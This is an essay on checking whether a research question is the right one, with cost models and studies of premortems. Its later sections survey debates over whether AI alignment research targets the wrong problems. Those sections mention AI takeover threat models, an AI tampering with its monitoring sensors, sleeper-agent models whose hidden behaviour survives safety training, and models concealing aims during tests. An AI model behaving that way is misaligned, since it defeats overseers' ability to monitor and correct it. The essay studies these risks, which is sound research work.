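The town council could find the flaw in the homelessness study in a few minutes by comparing the study's estimand with the council's goal. Other checks take more work. A structured debate can occupy 20 people for a day, and a team that spends its whole budget on checks has nothing left for solving the problem.

### The big approximation and the small one

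In *The Future of Data Analysis*, Tukey offered what he considered the most important maxim for his field: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question" than an exact answer to the wrong one. In the next sentence, which gets less attention, he wrote that data analysts have to make do with approximate answers because their knowledge of the problem is also approximate. So he didn't expect anyone to have exactly the right question either.

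The statistician George Box reportedly distinguished the "big approximation" made in stating a problem from the "small approximation" made in solving the problem as stated. Fieberg, Shertzer and colleagues (2010) report the remark second-hand at the end of *Integrated Population Modeling of Black Bears in Minnesota*, from a colleague who remembered Box saying it. In his Significance article, Hand equates the big approximation with the step from a substantive question to a statistical one.

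Checking the big approximation can mean settling for a less realistic model, as it did in the bear study. Fieberg and colleagues wanted to track the bear population using the age and sex of the animals that hunters killed. A more realistic model would have taken so long to fit that they could hardly have tested it, so they chose a simpler one and tried it on simulated populations, some of which broke its assumptions. In eight scenarios with 1,000 simulated datasets each, the estimated number of bears was often wrong, but the estimated yearly trend was usually accurate.

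One version of the model was sometimes unstable in these tests. When fitted to the real data, it implied that the bear population had recently grown by more than 20% a year, which was impossible with hunters killing about 20% of the bears annually. The margins of error were no help in judging the big approximation, because they left out the uncertainty from the simplified model itself. Fieberg and colleagues warn that this was arguably the greatest source of uncertainty and that the margins were often extremely narrow.

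Hand has "never been entirely convinced" by Tukey's and Box's remarks. He argues that what matters is how accurate both approximations are. Suppose a clinic wants to know its patients' average wait for an appointment. It could phone a random sample of patients, which would typically give an answer within three days of the truth. Or it could use its computer records, which give the exact average for patients who booked online. The exact answer to the wrong question is the better estimate if online patients wait one day less on average than patients in general, but a much worse one if they wait ten days less.

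Hand is right about this, but the clinic can calculate the likely error of its phone survey from the survey itself, while the online records don't show how different the other patients are. To find out, the clinic would have to phone some of them. Tukey's maxim is therefore the safer rule for someone who doesn't know the size of the gap. Hand nearly accepts this when he advises researchers to work on the wrong question only if they are confident that it is close enough to the right one.

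### When a check pays for itself

A simple model shows what the decision depends on. All the numbers are invented, and the values and costs could be in thousands of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | First example |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the formulation is right | 0.4 |
| $s$ | Chance of solving the problem as formulated | 0.5 |
| $V$ | Value of a right answer to the right problem | 100 |
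| $H$ | Harm from acting on an answer to the wrong problem | 0 |
| $C$ | Cost of solving | 12 |
| $c$ | Cost of the check | 1 |
| $d$ | Share of wrong formulations that the check catches | 0.6 |
| $f$ | Share of right formulations that the check rejects | 0.1 |

Suppose the team drops any project that fails the check. Dropping a wrong formulation saves the cost of solving it and avoids the expected harm. Dropping a right one loses the profit the project would have made on average. The gain from checking is

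$$(1-p)\,d\,(C+sH) - p\,f\,(sV-C) - c.$$

| | $C=12$, $H=0$ | $C=2$, $H=0$ | $C=2$, $H=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by dropping wrong formulations | 4.32 | 0.72 | 4.32 |
| Lost by dropping right ones | 1.52 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Cost of the check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain | 1.80 | −2.20 | 1.40 |

In the first case, the check is worth doing because solving the wrong problem wastes 12. In the second, solving the wrong problem wastes only 2, and each good project the team drops by mistake would have brought a larger net gain than in the first case, so even a free check would lose 1.2. The third case takes just as little to solve, but the answer could do damage, so the check is worth doing again. A hospital that will change its treatments because of a quick analysis has more reason to check the question than a student who will only discuss the analysis in a seminar.

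The formula also gives an upper limit on what a check is worth to anyone who drops rejected projects. A check that never made a mistake would save $(1-p)(C+sH)$, which is 7.2 in the first and third cases and 1.2 in the second.

The model's weak point is $p$, the chance that the formulation is right, because nobody can measure it. With the other numbers from the first case, the check is worth doing only if $p$ is below about 56%. A team that estimates $p$ at 80% will skip the check, which is a mistake if the true figure is 40%. The model can't correct that overconfidence, but the team can use it to work out how high $p$ must be to justify skipping the check.

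### Restating a problem instead of dropping it

Most researchers whose question fails a check will look for a better one. Suppose this costs another 1, and the new version again has a 40% chance of being right. The check passes 36% of all projects with a right formulation and sends 40% back for restating, so the chance of ending up with the right problem is

$$0.36 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.52,$$

up from 0.40 without the check. With $H$ at zero, that is worth 6 on average, and after paying for the check and the occasional restatement the team gains 4.6.

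The cost of solving doesn't affect this result, because the team solves one problem either way. When $C$ is 2, the same check therefore loses 2.2 if the team drops rejected projects and gains 4.6 if it restates them. As AI makes solving cheaper in some kinds of research, checks become less useful for stopping projects but remain useful for redirecting them. The new version can be less promising than the original; in this example, restating is worthwhile as long as the new version has more than a 17% chance of being right.

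If solving takes little enough work, a team can also answer both versions of the question. In his reply to Hand's 1994 paper, Tukey recommended fitting several models to the same data and then trying to understand any meaningful differences between the results. Hand agreed that exploring such differences is one way to work out what the question is. For the fuel data, this would have taken minutes and exposed the ambiguity. It works less well when each answer needs its own trial, and it can't help if both versions are wrong.

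### Dry runs and pilots

A dry run of results can go beyond listing possible results and responses. In the discussion of Hand's paper, the statistician Tony Greenfield said he had several times asked clients to draft their final report, including the tables and graphs they expected, before they drafted the research protocol.

The clinic's director could do this in half an hour. Suppose both kinds of caller cost the same, and a caller is worth the salary only if they get at least four more of every hundred patients seen within four weeks.

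| Extra patients seen per hundred | If the trial compares moving appointments with reminders only | If the trial compares moving appointments with the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Let the caller move appointments | Hire a caller |
| 2 | Let the caller move appointments | Don't hire one |
| 0 | Let the caller move appointments | Don't hire one |

The first comparison passed the clarity test, but all three results lead to the same action. Only a finding that moving appointments makes things worse would change the director's mind, and she thinks that very unlikely. The second comparison could determine whether she hires anyone. The dry run also shows that the trial must be precise enough to tell an effect of eight from an effect of two.

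The person who will act on the result should fill in the table. A researcher who fills it in alone may imagine a decision that nobody intends to make.

Greenfield also suggested simulating a study before carrying it out, which forces you to state how the data arise. To simulate his experiment, Kimball's engineer would have had to keep the particle diameters fixed and generate random percentages, so he would have discovered which of his numbers were the sample. Greenfield considered it fruitful to have clients draft the report, but he didn't compare them with clients who hadn't. Hand endorsed his suggestions but had reservations about the time they would take.

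A small pilot tests assumptions that nobody can check on paper. If the clinic's student phones 20 patients and only three answer, a trial of phone calls is probably a mistake. A pilot of 20 patients has an 88% chance of finding at least one case of a problem that affects one patient in ten, but only an 18% chance if the problem affects one in a hundred.

The pilot is useless for estimating the effect itself. With 20 patients in each group and about 80% of them attending, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 25 percentage points, and the director cares about a difference of four points. A researcher who drops a question because the pilot showed no benefit is probably rejecting a right formulation, which raises $f$.

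### Premortems and the 30% claim

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. In Klein's (2007) procedure from *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down reasons, and they take turns reading them out.

One of his examples comes close to an error of the third kind. A team was building state-of-the-art algorithms for military air campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing at the long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field, and planners there needed quick results. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

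Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened actually gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the often-quoted figure doesn't show that the reasons were more accurate.

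Later studies looked at more than the number of reasons. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a swine flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps only if the students were overconfident to begin with.

In a more informative 2016 experiment, Gallop and Bischoff divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams, gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo, and had experts score the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also identified more of the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

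But the organizers had already decided that the torpedo needed a new fuse, and the experiment didn't measure whether a premortem would lead a team to question that. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Ten teams starting a year of work on a game came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure, most of which concerned execution, communication and the complexity of the game. Surprisingly few teams then simplified their design, although complexity was one of their main worries.

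*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) also found that although premortems reduced overconfidence, people tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Researchers control which question they choose, so choosing the wrong one may be among the reasons for failure they are least likely to write down.

The usual instruction also directs attention away from errors of the third kind, because a project can go exactly to plan and still solve the wrong problem. A better instruction would be: "The study finished on time and its result was correct, but nobody could use it. Why?" Nobody seems to have tested this wording, but it takes no longer to use than Klein's.

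### Review before data collection

Reviewers for an academic journal normally see a study when it is finished. They may notice that it asked the wrong question, but by then the researchers have spent $C$. In a registered report, the journal reviews the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result.

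In 2021, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues reported how 353 researchers had rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers, mostly from psychology. On average, the registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, including the quality of the research question. On a scale from −4 to 4, they scored about one point higher for the rigor of their methods but only 0.13 points higher for novelty, a difference that chance could easily explain.

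This evidence is encouraging but limited. Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and careful ones may be more likely to. The raters also had no client or decision in mind, so they could judge whether a question was interesting and well put, but not whether it was the one somebody needed answered. Review in advance can delay a project by months, so it makes most sense for studies that are expensive or hard to repeat.

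### Checking too much

In the first example, passing the check raises a formulation's chance of being right from 40% to 60%. A second check of the same quality would then lose 0.4 on average, because it would be less likely to catch a wrong formulation and more likely to reject a right one. This assumes that the errors in the two checks are independent. If the same colleagues repeat the same debate, they will probably miss the same errors, and the loss will be greater.

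Restating the problem repeatedly has a limit too. Suppose the team produces new versions, each with a 40% chance of being right, until one passes the check. Because 40% of wrong versions also pass, the version that passes has only a 60% chance of being right, whether it was the second or the twentieth. To do better, the team needs a different kind of check or new information. Solving a small part of the problem may provide both.

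Some people have reasons to prolong the checking. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems in government, warn that participants may use them to water down a plan, or drag them out in a futile attempt to remove all risk. A plan with very little risk may have little or no upside. Repeated criticism can do the same to a research question, removing whatever somebody objects to until the question is safe but nobody needs the answer.

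A team can benefit from deciding in advance how long it will spend on checks and what finding would make it restate the problem. If a check turns up nothing that would change the question, the method or the decision, it is time to start solving the problem.

### Questions that become clear along the way

Sometimes a researcher can't state the right question until they have seen some data. Peng (2019), in *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, draws this lesson from Tukey. An analyst often starts with a vague question and sharpens it while working with the data.

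Tukey quoted a dispute about whether this is legitimate. The statistician Jack Kiefer held that the rational approach is to state the problem and the criterion of success, then find the design that suits them. He objected to altering the problem to justify a design the researcher already favors. George Barnard replied that this deductive approach was not the only rational one. He would start with designs already in use, see what they achieve, look for improvements and repeat, adjusting the designs and the criteria to each other.

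Barnard's description fits how people often learn what they want. Harvard's case studies changed Raiffa's idea of a good problem, and he could not have listed that objective beforehand. Kiefer's worry is also justified, because someone who is free to change the question can always choose one that happens to be answerable with the data.

Hand says researchers should formulate the question before they first look at the data. Requiring an exact question seems too strict for exploratory work, and Hand's 1994 paper doesn't require one. It allows informal exploration as long as the researcher has some idea of what would count as interesting, since any scatter of points has some structure. Methods that sort people into clusters, for instance, differ in what they treat as a cluster. Some produce compact groups, and others produce long, straggling chains in which the people at opposite ends have little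 in common. A clinic that wants to send the same message to everyone in a group needs compact groups.

Greenfield's example of exploration without any such idea is a study of cot deaths. Groups of people sat around a table and thought of questions, and the researchers, who had stated no hypotheses, recorded about 1,800 variables for each of roughly 1,000 deaths and 1,000 other children. Even if none of the variables were related to cot death, testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 90 significant results. Greenfield called the study a great waste of public funds.

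The cost model suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Exploring existing data usually takes little effort and does no harm if nobody acts on the results, so elaborate checks aren't worthwhile at that stage. They become worthwhile once the researcher has a definite question and is about to put a lot of time or money into it or advise someone to act. The clinic's student could look through last year's records for patterns that seem to predict missed appointments, write down the most useful one as an exact question, do a dry run with the director, and then test it on this year's records, which weren't used to find the pattern.

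## Whether alignment research is working on the wrong problems

Researchers in AI alignment usually can't ask anyone like the clinic's director, who could tell the student which results would change her plans. AI companies and governments use some of the research, but they can't confirm that it addresses the right problem, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet.

Kimball's engineer got a warning from his own calculations, but an alignment researcher may get none. If a company relies on a safety method that works on today's models but not on a far more capable one, the method's failure could be the first sign that researchers had studied the wrong problem.

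In the meantime, experiments on current models have to serve as proxies. Suppose a team finds that a training method stops today's models from lying. The formal question was whether the method works on those models, but the substantive question is whether it would work on later systems that are much better at hiding a lie. Doctors have followed many patients through the illness, so they know that traces of a virus are a poor guide to infectiousness after three weeks. Alignment researchers have no comparable experience to show how well their proxies work, because nobody has watched an AI system become far more capable than people.

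### Six problems with one name

Researchers also use "alignment" for different problems. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, lists six. The questions on the right are illustrations.

| What people call "the alignment problem" | A question that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI agents from taking over | Do models hide their aims during safety tests? |
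| Making AI reasoning intelligible to people | Can an auditor tell why a model refused a loan? |
| Making AI good at tasks as specified | How often does a coding agent do what the user asked? |
| Strengthening human agency instead of eroding it | Do people with an AI adviser still make their own decisions? |
| Teaching AI agents what people value | Can a model predict which outcomes people prefer? |
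| Securing good long-term results for society | How does AI shift power between companies and governments? |

Grietzer argues that anyone who puts one of these problems at the center relies on a theory, often unstated, about how that problem relates to the other five. The essay's main example is the view, from the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s, that teaching AI agents human values is effectively necessary to prevent a takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future.

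Grietzer doubts that complete knowledge of human values is either necessary or sufficient for alignment. People treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want, and an AI could understand what people value without caring about it. A flawless study of whether models can predict people's preferences could therefore be an error of the third kind for someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover.

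People who do focus on takeover still need to decide what would count as success. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) starts from two goals. The first, safety, is avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against their designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. The second, benefits, is having access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. He calls an AI superintelligent if it is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task.

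| Outcome | Do people avoid a loss of control? | Do they build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | No | | |
| Avoiding the problem | Yes | No | |
| Handling the problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Solving the problem also requires Benefits. The other two successful outcomes may also provide them, since people might get similar benefits from narrower AI systems.

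Carlsmith deliberately chose a definition that doesn't require methods to work on the most powerful AI possible, let careful developers keep up with reckless ones, or keep people safe forever. He expects the first safe superintelligent systems to help with those tasks.

Suppose a team finds a way to supervise systems slightly above the threshold for superintelligence, but the method would fail on much more powerful systems. Carlsmith could count this as progress on the right problem, while someone who wants a single method that works at every level of capability would say the team had studied the wrong problem.

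### The charge that most work misses the hard part

Nate Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, argues that most of the field is not working on the problem he expects to be fatal. He thinks an AI's abilities will at some point start to extend far beyond its training, while the good behavior it learned in training will not. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn". His analogy is evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented birth control.

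Soares goes through other researchers' plans and asks whether each would help with this problem if it achieved its own aims. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. The proposal therefore assumes that the hard part is already solved.

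Soares is kinder to a project by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who suspects that very different minds form many of the same concepts. If so, researchers might be able to find a concept inside an AI and aim the AI at it. Soares doubts the central hypothesis and doesn't expect the project to succeed, but he counts it as a real attempt because success would solve a large part of the alignment problem. He also endorses interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, although he thinks most of its researchers aim too low.

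This is a dry run that considers only the case in which the project succeeds. It takes almost no effort and separates two judgments that people often confuse, whether a project will work and whether it would matter if it did. However, Soares applied it to his own understanding of his colleagues' views, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. His survey also describes the field as it was in 2022.

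Today's questions are wrong in the way Soares describes only if abilities outrun good behavior and methods developed before that point stop working after it. The first condition would look more likely if systems' aims changed as they gained major new abilities outside training, for instance by building up their own notes and tools. It would look less likely if their aims stayed the same through several such gains.

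But Soares says his view predicts little advance evidence beyond what people already had in 2022. He could therefore respond to any reassuring result by saying that the turn hasn't come yet. To make his view easier to test, he would have to say how capable a system must be before its good behavior counts against his view.

### How funding could favor easy problems

To explain why researchers would neglect the hard part, Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

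He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him.

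To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. At the end of each grant, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second have enough results to get their grants renewed. After two rounds, two people are still working on hard problems and 18 on easy ones, so the share working on easy problems has risen from 50% to 90%.

This calculation doesn't depend on which problems are useful. The field would end up the same if the easy problems were the important ones, and Wentworth acknowledges that his model allows for this. The model can therefore explain why a field concentrates on easy problems, but not show that doing so is a mistake. Wentworth takes that claim as given and refers readers to other posts for the arguments, including the one by Soares.

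Part of the model is easy to check by asking experts to rate the difficulty and importance of past grant proposals, then seeing which researchers got renewals. If renewals depended on visible output and hardly at all on importance, that would support his account of selection, but it wouldn't show whether the neglected proposals would have helped.

Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch away from hard problems before funders have any influence. He imagines Carol, who realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. She may then say her work is a step toward the full problem, or that it will help make near-term AIs safe enough to solve the rest.

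People surely do sometimes flinch from a hard problem and find an explanation for working on an easier one. But Wentworth says the details of these explanations hardly matter, because someone who flinches can always find another. His account is difficult to refute because it treats a good reason for choosing an easier problem the same as an excuse. Telling them apart requires examining the reason itself, for example by checking whether earlier work on the easier problem helped anyone with the harder one.

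His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says tend to see ways to approach the hard problems. If he is right, these recruits should produce results that other researchers can use on those problems. Their continued interest alone would not be enough evidence.

### When an easy problem is the right one

The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this dispute takes place, and users later reviewed it there. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticizes is correct prioritization, because people should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. A long list of weak alignment projects would therefore not prove that the field has gone wrong.

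How far ease should count depends on whether the hard problem exists. Let $h$ be the chance that it does, $a$ the chance that someone would then solve it in time, and $b$ the chance that researchers solve the easier problems. If a good outcome requires solving every problem that exists, its probability is

$$b\,(1 - h + ha).$$

Suppose $a$ is 2% and $b$ is 50%, and a new team could raise either by one percentage point. The hard problem is then the better choice if $h$ is above about 68%. If the team could raise $b$ by ten points but $a$ by only one, the hard problem would be the better choice only if $h$ were above about 97%.

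Soares and the reviewer could therefore both be reasoning correctly from different estimates. The formula is crude because it leaves out any help that work on easier problems gives with the hard one, which would favor the reviewer. The formula also shows why a researcher can't justify a choice by ease alone. If the hard problem certainly exists and nobody has any chance of solving it, then solving the easier ones achieves nothing in this model.

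Another reviewer liked the post but questioned its view that the field of alignment exists to solve one big problem. This reviewer thinks people can do great work by following well-developed curiosity and taste, and would rather the field aim for deep scientific understanding. On that view, a question can be the right one to study even if nobody can say how answering it would lead to a safe superintelligent system.

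Someone who holds this view still needs a way to recognize a bad question. A reasonable sign of understanding is that a result correctly predicts how new kinds of models behave. If most results applied only to the models they were developed on, today's questions would fail this test too.

### Working forward from what succeeds

Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, works both backward from a problem and forward from a promising technique. In the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects*, he says working forward is probably underrated in much of alignment research. He has seen junior researchers spend a month reading criticisms of every approach and lose motivation, when some of the experiments would have taken an hour.

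When he works forward, he tries an idea for a day or so, writes up the results and a possible motivation, and asks colleagues whether to continue. In one project, he paid people to write questions that test whether a model says it wants power, and each round took about a week. One weekend he had language models write the tests instead, and he soon had hundreds. The early result was so much more promising than those from his other project that he switched.

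He thinks working forward is best when experiments are quick and a new kind of model has just appeared, because many easy discoveries are then available. He recommends working backward when earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries, or when a safety problem needs solving before companies build more capable models. He advises junior researchers not to rely entirely on working forward unless a mentor can tell them whether their direction matters.

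The "sleeper agents" experiments, one of his best-known projects, depended partly on working backward. A colleague spent a week thinking about which kind of dangerous model would be most worth creating for study. The experiments found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behavior.

In a comment on the interview, Wentworth objected to Perez's method, which he described as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He expected it to produce publications reliably but make almost no difference, because someone else would probably have done something similar.

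Perez's account gives this objection some support. He treats it as a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to give feedback or the first one takes a month to set up. This rule helps people learn quickly but also filters out problems that are slow to study, even important ones. Perez allows exceptions for very good ideas. He also says he chose to study whether models know they are being tested partly because other people considered it important, so his method depends on their being right.

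Perez replied that the dispute is partly about what alignment research lacks. If it has promising ideas but too few people carrying them out, a fast and skilled team could double the good work on one of them. He agreed that his approach is wrong if the existing ideas are poor or already receive more work than they deserve. He also told readers to ignore his advice if they don't like his research.

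This reply is unusually useful because it includes the conditions under which the method would fail. Someone could test Wentworth's objection by sampling projects that began this way and counting how often another team independently reached the same result within a year. Perez says that when another group seems to be doing the same thing, its problem almost always turns out to be somewhat different. This is weak evidence against the idea that his projects are replaceable, but it doesn't show that they are important.

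### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that a correct solution to a real problem can make things worse. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release until someone appears to have solved it. They don't notice or understand an illegible problem, so it won't stop them from allowing the release.

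Suppose leaders will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve the one problem the leaders can see, which would take five years. A second, hidden problem would take eight, so the system would be out for three years before that problem was solved. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in three years, that period grows to five. If someone instead explains the hidden problem well enough for leaders to take it seriously, they wait the full eight years. Wei Dai therefore considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it.

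This differs slightly from Kimball's error, because researchers have solved a problem that people actually wanted solved. The harm comes from treating one solved problem as permission to go ahead.

The argument depends on leaders delaying release until the visible problem is solved. One commenter doubted they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A single contract is weak evidence of what leaders would do if they expected a catastrophe. But if they would release the system anyway, solving the visible problem makes it safer without bringing the release date forward.

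Release decisions would provide the best evidence for or against Wei Dai's argument. The argument would gain support if companies repeatedly delayed a system because of a particular problem and released it soon after fixing that problem, and would lose support if release dates followed competitors' announcements regardless of which problems remained unsolved.

Work on the visible problem may also be a step toward solving the hidden one. Wei Dai attributes this argument to the researcher Paul Christiano, who defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Making current models follow instructions might teach researchers what they need to know to align more capable ones. Wentworth holds a similar view to Wei Dai's for different reasons. He worries less about false confidence than about work on visible problems that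 makes the hidden ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. He is wary of arguing, as Wei Dai does, against doing something good on the grounds that other people will respond badly.

The original post named no hidden problems, which made its advice hard to apply. Another commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Wei Dai later published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, and suggested that leaders should assume there are important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, and avoid making major decisions based only on the visible ones. That suggestion may matter more than any problem on his list. It applies $q$, the chance that the right formulation is missing from a team's list, to a decision about releasing AI.

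### Reasons that could justify any question

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that researchers start to go wrong when they choose questions by predicting their effect on the world. The future could go in so many ways that people can usually find a scenario in which the work they already want to do would help.

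One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers a colleague defending it as alignment research, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

He also criticizes the "overhang" argument. Some researchers said that rapid AI progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and less dangerous. The argument holds only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits later progress. But other people used similar reasoning to speed up other parts of AI development, so fewer limits remained.

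Ngo says several people who care about safety now take seriously the idea that AI could improve its own software fast enough to cause runaway progress without more chips. If it could, the supply of chips would not limit progress in the way the argument requires.

Ngo took part in some of these events, so he knows things an outsider wouldn't, but he is guessing at other people's motives. Christiano disputes that RLHF was very important for ChatGPT. Ngo retracted one criticism of another researcher after receiving more evidence. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, since judging that would require the kind of prediction he distrusts. He is more confident that people's stated reasons did little to restrain what they chose to do.

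If that is true, writing down a purpose before choosing a question protects less against error in alignment than at the clinic. The director can tell the student that a proposed purpose is false, but nobody can do that for a purpose that depends on what happens in ten years.

Ngo recommends aiming for deep scientific understanding and stating publicly which beliefs a decision depends on. The first standard is nearly as flexible as the one he criticizes, because almost any project can claim to seek understanding. The second is easier to check. If researchers record the belief that justifies their question and later learn that it is false, they should change the question or explain why not. If most of them kept the question and found a new reason for it, that would support Ngo's charge.

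A commenter raised a practical difficulty. In early 2023, their research group discussed giving language models room to write out their reasoning, but published nothing about it because the idea could have made AI more capable. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping people and getting funding. Wentworth's account of selection would predict this, since funders can see published results but not withheld ones.

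### Disagreements about purpose and disagreements about fact

Grietzer describes a clash over work that makes AI systems better at their tasks. Many mainstream AI researchers call this work alignment, while people who mainly fear an AI takeover often dismiss it as ordinary product improvement.

Asking the first group to suppose that more reliable systems do nothing to prevent a takeover would show what kind of disagreement this is. Some would still want to make systems reliable, because they care about users who need correct answers today. Their purpose differs from the second group's, and no experiment could show that their question is wrong. Others would stop, because they had expected reliability to help prevent a takeover. They share the second group's purpose and disagree with it about a fact.

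The same test helps with the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services instead of one general agent. In Carlsmith's terms, this could avoid the alignment problem and still provide the benefits. Soares calls it an attempt to get around the problem, and he is glad that some people are looking for a way around. His objection is a prediction rather than a complaint about purpose. He expects someone to build a dangerous general system before the narrow ones can prevent it.

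The reviewer who wants the field to seek understanding may value understanding for itself, which is a different purpose from Wentworth's. The reviewer may also share Wentworth's purpose of making AI safe but have a different theory of how research succeeds, in which curiosity is the surest route.

Most of the other disputes are about facts, and researchers could investigate some of them now by studying what funders reward, how often teams duplicate each other's results and what makes companies delay a release. The dispute about the sharp left turn is harder to settle, because the decisive evidence may not arrive until someone has built a system whose failure nobody could undo.

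The field doesn't have to settle that question before dividing up its work. Soares says he would start to think the odds were favorable if people were pursuing about a hundred fairly independent approaches to the hard problem, even if he doubted each one. If each had a 2% chance of success, five approaches would give about a 10% chance that at least one works, and a hundred would give about 87%. But 87% would be much too high if all hundred teams had misstated the problem in the same way.

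## Checking an alignment research question step by step

Each of those hundred teams could check its own question before starting work. Suppose that in early 2024 one team wants to learn whether an AI model has harmful aims. It plans to ask, *How well do sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts people can understand?* Many researchers have worked on this question, so we can apply the checks to it and then see what they found. This example only illustrates the checks and doesn't test them, because anyone who applies them now already knows the results.

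### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom corresponds to one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across the whole list) and using only a few concepts at a time.

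A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates the list $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, the $\mathbf{d}_j$ are learned directions, and nearly all the strengths $z_j$ are zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the gap between the two sides, while limiting how many strengths are above zero. Each direction with its strength is called a latent. Researchers read the passages that activate a latent and try to name what they have in common, such as legal terms.

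In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a model's lists of 2,304 numbers. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Nobody knows the model's true concepts, so researchers can't check the latents against them and have relied on proxies such as the reconstruction error.

### Purpose, formulations and exact quantities

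Suppose the team is advising a company that will decide in six months whether to release a model. If the team asks why the company wants understandable parts, it will find that they are only a means to avoid releasing a model with harmful aims. A detector that nobody could understand might work equally well for that purpose.

The team then writes two rival formulations and what each one assumes.

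| | Detection | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do autoencoders help detect a known kind of harmful intent, such as an intention to deceive the user? | Do autoencoders help auditors find a harmful aim that nobody told them to look for? |
| Main assumption | The team has labeled examples, and later cases will resemble them | The aim leaves a trace that auditors can recognize among thousands of latents |
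| Simple alternative | A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to the labeled examples | Talking to the model |

To pass the clarity test, the questions need more detail:

- *Detection:* Of every hundred deceptive replies the model gives in its first month, how many more would a detector built from latents catch than a linear probe, if each wrongly flagged one honest reply in a thousand?
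- *Discovery:* Of every hundred models with a concealed aim, how many more would the company's auditors identify in a week if they had an autoencoder as well as their usual tools?

Both versions include a comparison, which the original question lacks. If asked "how well", a clairvoyant would want to know what to compare against and how well people need to understand the parts.

The dry run shows a bigger problem with the original question.

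| Question | Possible result | What the team would do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reconstruction error falls by a third | Give the same advice as before |
| Original | Reconstruction error stays the same | Give the same advice as before |
| Detection | Latents catch more deception | Monitor the model with latents |
| Detection | Latents catch no more | Monitor it with the probe, which costs less |
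| Discovery | Auditors identify 20 more models per hundred | Use autoencoders in the audit |
| Discovery | Auditors identify no more | Spend the time on other tools |

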